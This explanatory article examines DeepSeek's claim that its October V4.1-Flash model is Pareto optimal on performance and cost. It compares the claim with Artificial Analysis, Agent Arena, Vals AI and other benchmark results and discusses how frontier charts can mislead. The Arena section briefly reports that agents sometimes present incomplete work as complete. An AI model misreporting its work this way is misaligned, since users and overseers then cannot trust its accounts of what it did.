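Including the cost of having a person check the results can change which model is cheapest. Counting only tokens, V4-Flash costs about $0.19 per solved task and the October model $0.26. If a person also spends ten minutes checking each result, at a dollar a minute, the cost per solved task would be about $19 with V4-Flash, $13 with the October model and $22 with GPT-6 Astra. V4-Flash becomes more expensive than the October model because it produces more failures to check.

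### How a performance–cost curve can mislead

A curve based on one benchmark may look different on another. In the Fireworks results that 18924485322 quotes, the September version of V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra score almost the same on DeepSWE, but Astra leads by 50.4% to 34.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. Astra would stay on a frontier for that exam however much more expensive it was. The axis label shows whether a chart covers one test or an average of many.

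Mixed testers and harnesses are harder to spot, because the points look the same whoever measured them. The September version of V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% in mini-swe-agent and 65.6% in Codex, and plotting both scores would make it look like two different models. Costs also vary, although Fireworks' average of $0.43 for the September version is fairly close to the $0.49 on DeepSeek's chart. When a caption names the harness for only one of the models, as DeepSeek's does, that is a reason to look for the source of the other models' results.

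Lines between points can suggest options that don't exist. There is no model halfway between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so the strictly correct line stays flat at GPT-5.5's score until it reaches Fable 5's cost, then jumps to Fable 5's score. V4.1-Flash is a partial exception because users can set its effort to values between the plotted ones.

Buyers can also get a cost and score between those of two models by splitting their tasks between them. In the June table, sending about half of the tasks to GLM-5.2 and the rest to GPT-5.5 would cost $5.65 on average, the same as GPT-5.4, but solve 56% instead of 52%. If the frontier includes such mixes, GPT-5.4 is no longer on it.

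HAL appears to use the wider definition. Its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* covers 50 coding tasks and marks three of 33 entries as Pareto optimal. The sorting procedure would keep seven, including an entry for DeepSeek R1 that solved nothing but was the cheapest at $4.16. HAL's three are exactly the entries that no mixture of the others can beat, if a mixture can also include doing nothing at no cost.

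A straight line represents such mixtures only when the cost axis is linear. The midpoint between $0.20 and $20 on DeepSeek's logarithmic axis is $2, but sending half the tasks to each model would cost $10.10 on average.

Without error bars, a frontier looks more certain than it is. Datacurve's error margins for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 overlapped in June, so Fable 5 might not belong on the frontier. Drawing a frontier also favours lucky results, because it keeps the highest scores, which are partly due to luck. Even if every model were tested fairly, some frontier points would probably drop in a second round of tests. This effect grows with the number of models and effort settings on the chart.

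Price changes can shift the frontier without any new tests. According to *Unofficial Community Analysis*, a price cut for MiMo-V2.5 Pro lowered its cost per solved task on DeepSWE from $10.20, about the same as GPT-5.5's in June, to $0.69, about a fifteenth as much. A chart therefore needs a date and, for DeepSeek's models, the pricing hours it assumes.

### Earlier curves and the claim of a first

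HAL was already publishing performance–cost charts in 2025, before DeepSeek published its own. HAL's charts had error bars showing the range between runs and a panel where visitors can enter new token prices. HAL's costs ignore the discount for cached input, so they overstate what agents cost, most of all for models with large cache discounts, such as DeepSeek's.

Datacurve's leaderboard has its own chart of DeepSWE score against cost, and visitors can replace cost with output tokens or steps. Its scale is linear. The arrow labelled "most efficient" points to the upper right, so cheap models are on the right, not on the left as in most other charts.

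Artificial Analysis had already placed a DeepSeek model on such a frontier. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, described the company's chart on 31 July, the day the model was released. The chart has a logarithmic cost axis, a dotted "Pareto line" and a green box marking the most attractive combinations of performance and cost. V4-Flash-0731 was at the far left of the box. It scored 50 on the company's index of general ability, at about $0.028 per task. Willison thought it might be the best value available at the time.

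The press mostly repeated the cost. *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, led with V4-Flash costing 1/105 as much per task as Fable 5. That ratio leaves out performance, the curve's vertical axis, where Fable 5 scored higher.

V4-Flash probably kept its place on the curve for only about two weeks. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 51 points and $0.05 per task. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% the day before V4-Flash-0731 came out. In mid-August DeepSeek raised its own prices, which made the worked example in the discussion of costs two to four times as expensive. If the cost of Artificial Analysis's tasks rose by as much, V4-Flash went up to between $0.06 and $0.11 per task, and Luna dominated it because it was now cheaper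 as well as one point better.

DeepSeek's October chart may be the first performance–cost curve that the company has published itself. Dale treats it as a novelty, greeting it with a Chinese phrase that means roughly "live long enough and you'll see everything". DeepSeek doesn't call it a first. The company's list of past announcements has 18 earlier entries going back to July 2024, but it omits V4-Flash-0731, so it is too incomplete to settle the question. DeepSeek came close in September, when its technical report showed how the DeepSWE score of V4.1-Flash rose with the number of output tokens, and the October chart added prices and competitors.

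## Comparing the claims with measurements by others

Checking DeepSeek's curve directly would mean rerunning both versions of V4.1-Flash on DeepSWE and recording the scores and costs. Outside testers have mostly run the October version on other tests. Their results can't confirm the 77% or the $0.20 because the tasks are different, but they can show whether the update improved the model on work that DeepSeek didn't choose, and how it compares with rivals under the same conditions.

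### Six points better and a cent cheaper

Artificial Analysis runs ten evaluations itself and combines the results into one weighted score, the Intelligence Index. The table lists the evaluations in version 4.3.2 of the index and the September model's results from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*.

| Evaluation | What it tests | V4.1-Flash, September |
|---|---|---|
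| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | knowledge work done by an agent | 1421 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | real-world work tasks done by an agent | 1600 |
| AutomationBench-AA | routines across business software | 69% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | jobs on the command line | 27% |
| SciCode | scientific coding | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 39% |
| GDP.pdf | reasoning about professional documents | 13% |
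| CritPt | physics problems | 14% |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | −5 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | reasoning over long texts | 84% |

The first two results are Elo ratings, which rank models through head-to-head comparisons. AA-Omniscience runs from −100 to 100, and −5 means the model gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

Only two of the index's tests, Terminal-Bench and SciCode, are mainly about coding, so the index is a poor check on a DeepSWE score. But it does include two tests from DeepSeek's September table. DeepSeek reported 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about four points higher than Artificial Analysis found, and 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, about two points lower than Artificial Analysis found. These two comparisons show no sign that DeepSeek systematically inflates its scores.

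At maximum effort, the October version scores 45 on v4.3.2 of the index, compared with 39 for the September version. It ranks second among the 121 models in its class, open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. vLLM's guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, calls the release "a minor update", which fits the unchanged design better than the six-point gain.

The cost per task fell from $0.27 to $0.26, with both versions at DeepSeek's peak prices. DeepSeek's English-language claim of a Pareto improvement therefore holds on a test the company didn't run. But the saving is about 4%, or at most 7% allowing for rounding, while DeepSeek's chart shows a 59% saving on DeepSWE.

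Shorter outputs could explain the whole saving on the index. The September version generated an average of 89,000 output tokens per task, which cost about $0.11 at $1.20 per million, or 40% of its cost per task. The October version generated 17% fewer output tokens over the whole index. If output per task fell by the same proportion, the saving would be a little under two cents per task. There is no sign that the model also took fewer steps on the index, though it probably did on DeepSWE.

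The update may have helped most with long coding jobs, which make up all of DeepSWE but only a small part of the index. Alternatively, DeepSeek's chart may use prices from different hours for the two versions, in which case the real saving on DeepSWE would be 18%. The small saving on the index makes this second explanation a little more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Shorter than before, longer than most

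The October version produced 210 million output tokens on the index, compared with 253 million for the September version, which supports DeepSeek's claim of shorter outputs. Artificial Analysis still describes the October version as "very verbose" because the median for comparable models is 140 million.

The September version produced 81% more output than the median, so even if the update cut that by a sixth, the model would still be 50% above the median. The median also depends on which models are included. Artificial Analysis compares the model with every large open-weight model, including ones that don't write out their reasoning. The median model in this class scores only 19 on the index, and some weaker models may produce less output because they stop early on hard tasks.

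Still, a model can reach a similar score with far less text. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* uses a slightly older version of the index, v4.3, on which the September version of V4.1-Flash scored 40 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored 39. Grok needed less than a third as many output tokens (77 million), but it cost almost four times as much per task ($1.04) because its tokens are much more expensive. Buyers notice V4.1-Flash's longer output mainly as waiting time.

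Waiting time is harder to judge because output speed depends on the provider as well as the model. Artificial Analysis measured 230 output tokens per second for the October version, compared with 209 for the September version and a median of 78 for comparable models. If the new version generates 17% fewer tokens at a 10% higher speed, its output takes about 25% less time. Of these two changes, only the reduction in tokens clearly comes from the new weights.

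Two sets of figures for the September version show how large that effect can be. Artificial Analysis listed it at 194 tokens per second and 414 seconds per task on one page, and at 209 tokens per second and 312 seconds per task on another, with the same number of tokens per task. The model had not changed, yet the time fell by a quarter, as much as the estimated gain from the October update. Testing DeepSeek's claim of faster completion would require running both versions side by side on the same hardware.

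### Rivals on the index

In November, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and its cheaper Muse Ember at 36. These scores may come from a later version of the index than the October model's 45, and small differences between versions can reverse a close ranking. For example, the September version of V4.1-Flash scored one point lower on v4.3.2 of the index than on v4.3, without being retrained.

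Larger revisions to the index make scores from different versions useless for comparison. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* lists DeepSeek's July model at 50, five points above the October one. The July score comes from version 4.1 of the index, which had nine evaluations, including an older Terminal-Bench and an easier science test that version 4.3.2, used for the October score, no longer includes. Charting the two scores together would make it look as if DeepSeek's models had got worse.

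The cost figures are not directly comparable either. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported about $0.03 per task for the July model, $0.86 for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. The October model's $0.26 is almost nine times the July figure, but it comes from different tasks and higher token prices.

The October model and Muse Wonder are therefore about level on the index, while Fable 5.2 is far ahead of both. A 20-point gap is too large for a minor revision to explain. The order was reversed on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek's model scored 77 and Fable 5.2 scored 74.3 in their developers' own tests.

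V4.1-Flash, at $0.26 per task, is almost certainly cheaper than Muse Wonder. Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder, so Wonder could match V4.1-Flash only if Ember cost about half a cent. The same ratio makes Ember cheaper than V4.1-Flash unless Wonder costs more than about $13 per task. Fable 5.2 probably costs more than ten times as much as V4.1-Flash, judging by what Fable 5 cost in August.

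V4.1-Flash may not be on this index's frontier, though. *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model in October (Brand and Lambert, 2026). If MiMo also costs $0.26 or less per task, it dominates DeepSeek's model on the index. This is quite possible, because MiMo is the cheaper of the two in real use on Arena.

### Real sessions on Arena

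The company Arena ranks AI models by how they perform for visitors to its website. In its Agent Arena, people bring their own work and the site assigns a model at random. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, about 26% of them writing or debugging code. The rest included research, planning, and making documents and images.

Arena then collects five signals from each session:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
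- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

For each of five signals, Arena compares sessions that used a given model with the average across all the models, each weighted equally. It then averages the five differences to get the model's "net improvement". Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a model that succeeds on 80% replaces the weakest one, the average rises to 70% and the first model's net improvement drops from +10 to 0, even though it still succeeds on 70% of tasks.

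The main strength of this method is random assignment, because no model gets an easier set of users. Its weakness is that users can approve incorrect work. Arena itself found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. DeepSWE's hidden tests would catch a missing feature that a user overlooked.

DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a news item that the site labels as machine-generated, reported the October result: first among open models and 11th overall, after 7,498 sessions, with a net improvement of 5.13% and a median cost of about $0.18 per task. Arena's own frontier list confirms the 5.13% and puts the cost at $0.19. The small difference in cost is unsurprising, since Arena calculates the median over the last 14 days. These are the neighbouring models on Arena's list:

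| Model | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 (Max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +3.74% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | +2.86% | $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | +2.54% | $0.06 |

The October model's position on the frontier is less secure against MiMo-V2.6-Pro than on the other side. Its 1.4-point lead over MiMo could be luck, and if the two models were equally good, MiMo would push it off the frontier at $0.12. For a yes-or-no signal recorded in all 7,498 sessions, the standard error would be at most √(0.25/7498), or 0.6 points. The error is larger for some signals because many users never click a button or comment.

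GPT-6.1 Sol scores 8.6 points higher than DeepSeek's model, a gap too large to be luck, and costs $0.56 more per task. Many people would pay that for work that matters to them. On DeepSWE, however, DeepSeek's model beat both Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to 智东西, a Chinese technology site.

The close match between Arena's $0.19 and the $0.20 on DeepSeek's chart is a coincidence. The two figures come from different tasks, and Arena reports a median while DeepSeek reports an average. If five tasks cost $0.05, $0.10, $0.19, $0.40 and $1.50, the median is $0.19 and the average is $0.45. The cost ratio to GPT-6 Astra is a better check, because it compares two models on the same work. Astra costs about 22 times as much as DeepSeek's model on Arena and 33 times as much on DeepSWE, so DeepSeek's large cost advantage carries over to real use.

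Models don't stay on this frontier for long. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed nine models on it, none from DeepSeek, and all nine are absent from the list that includes the October model. On 18 November, Arena replaced net improvement with a new index. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on a later Arena coding leaderboard, 107 points ahead of the second model. DeepSeek's model is not among those ranked fifth to 15th and is presumably lower.

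DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 did better on Code Arena: WebDev, a narrower Arena test that covers building web pages. 智东西 reported on 19 October that it was the top open model on that test with 1,670 points, above Claude Opus 5 and 12 points behind GPT-6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point gap means users would prefer GPT-6 Sol's page about 52% of the time. DeepSeek's model was also on the frontier in Arena's chart for this test.

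### What users and researchers thought

The favourable assessments are mostly about value for money. Brand and Lambert call the attention the model received "well-deserved" and say it dominates the chart of performance against price on DeepSWE. Their evidence comes from the same benchmark DeepSeek used, so they endorse the result without measuring it again. They also cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% on its tokens, which would mean the low price doesn't depend on a subsidy. In *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, Osawa judged that the improvements bring the model "closer to frontier models", a more modest verdict than the headline.

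Reporters at 智东西 asked the October version for a 3D scene of ancient Kaifeng and a racing game that runs in a web browser. It completed both on the first try, for about 6 yuan ($0.90) in total. The reporters praised the scene's depth and the game's playability, but found the human figures crude and blocky. Both projects resemble DeepSeek's own demonstrations, so the test favored the model. The projects cost about $0.45 each, more than twice as much as the average DeepSWE attempt on DeepSeek's chart.

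Franzen reported that early outside evidence on the September version suggested good value rather than a clear lead in ability. Vals AI (2026), which tests models on professional and coding tasks, found much the same. It scored that version at 57.86% on its index, 15th of 56 models and just ahead of the next open model, Kimi K3, at 57.81%. V4.1-Flash cost $0.30 per test and Kimi K3 cost $6.47, about 21 times as much. Their scores on Vibe Code Bench were 0.2 points apart, but V4.1-Flash took 15 minutes per task and Kimi K3 took an hour and a half.

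In one Vals AI test, the September version scored 74.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while DeepSeek reported between 84.1% and 90.6% across eight set-ups. Vals AI ran the model at high effort instead of maximum, which probably explains some of the gap, but DeepSeek reports that such settings keep most of the accuracy. Differences in harness or time limits may explain the rest. Buyers will probably get lower scores than DeepSeek's with their own set-ups.

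The October version did badly on a test of tax work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents must review client records, spot problems the client may have missed and produce reliable work. An attempt passes only if it meets a 95% threshold on the grading criteria. DeepSeek's model passed 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 6% for Muse Wonder and 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Every model fails most of the time at that threshold, so V4.1-Flash might do better on easier tax work, but its coding scores are not evidence that it can be trusted with a tax return.

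### Does the August complaint still apply?

A complaint about V4-Flash in August 2026 was that it did worse on real tasks than its benchmark scores suggested. A coding test by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, gave results consistent with that. V4-Flash came last of 17 models, solving 65% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73%. The two were only a point apart on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. Each model had only 63 runs, so the 8-point gap in the coding test amounts to about five runs. V4-Flash also finished behind Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer.

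Arena's results from real users were also unimpressive. 0dev's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Debuts at #21 Overall in Agent Arena Benchmark*, a post on an anonymous summary site, reports a net improvement of 1.98% for the July version after more than 12,500 sessions.

The October version of V4.1-Flash ranked ten places higher on Arena, with a net improvement of 5.13%, although the set of competing models had changed. Vals AI had already found large gains in the September version, including ten points on Vibe Code Bench. It also found that V4.1-Flash cost less per test than V4-Flash on most agent benchmarks, despite higher token prices, because it used far fewer tokens.

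A milder form of the complaint still applies, because DeepSWE makes the October model look closer to the best American models than it is in general use. The model is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but ten points behind it in Arena's real sessions. The DeepSWE score could still be accurate, since most Arena tasks aren't coding and users judge more than whether code passes a test.

### Claim by claim

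DeepSeek claims in its Chinese announcement that the model is Pareto optimal "in several harnesses", but none of these tests checks this across harnesses. The Agent Arena ranking varies only the model. In a separate study of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, Arena found that the harness can change the cost significantly even when success rates are similar, so a model that is Pareto optimal in one harness may not be in another.

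| Claim | What DeepSeek said | What others found | Did they measure the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 77.0% on DeepSWE, up from 74.2% | Artificial Analysis: 45, up from 39. Arena: first among open models | No. Both used other tasks, and Artificial Analysis also found a gain |
| Cost | about $0.20 per attempt, down from $0.49, on its chart | Artificial Analysis: $0.26, down from $0.27. Arena: median of $0.18 to $0.19 | No. Other tasks, and Arena reports a median |
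| Speed | faster task completion | Artificial Analysis: 230 tokens per second, up from 209 | No. This is writing speed, not the time to finish a task |
| Output length | shorter outputs | Artificial Analysis: 210 million tokens, down from 253 million | Yes, though DeepSeek gave no figure to compare |
| Improvement on the September version | better performance and cost | Artificial Analysis: higher score, slightly lower cost | Yes, on other tasks, with a much smaller saving |
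| Place on the frontier | a new Pareto optimum in several harnesses (Chinese text only) | Arena: on the frontier in Agent Arena and WebDev | Partly. Same definition, but other tasks and no comparison of harnesses |
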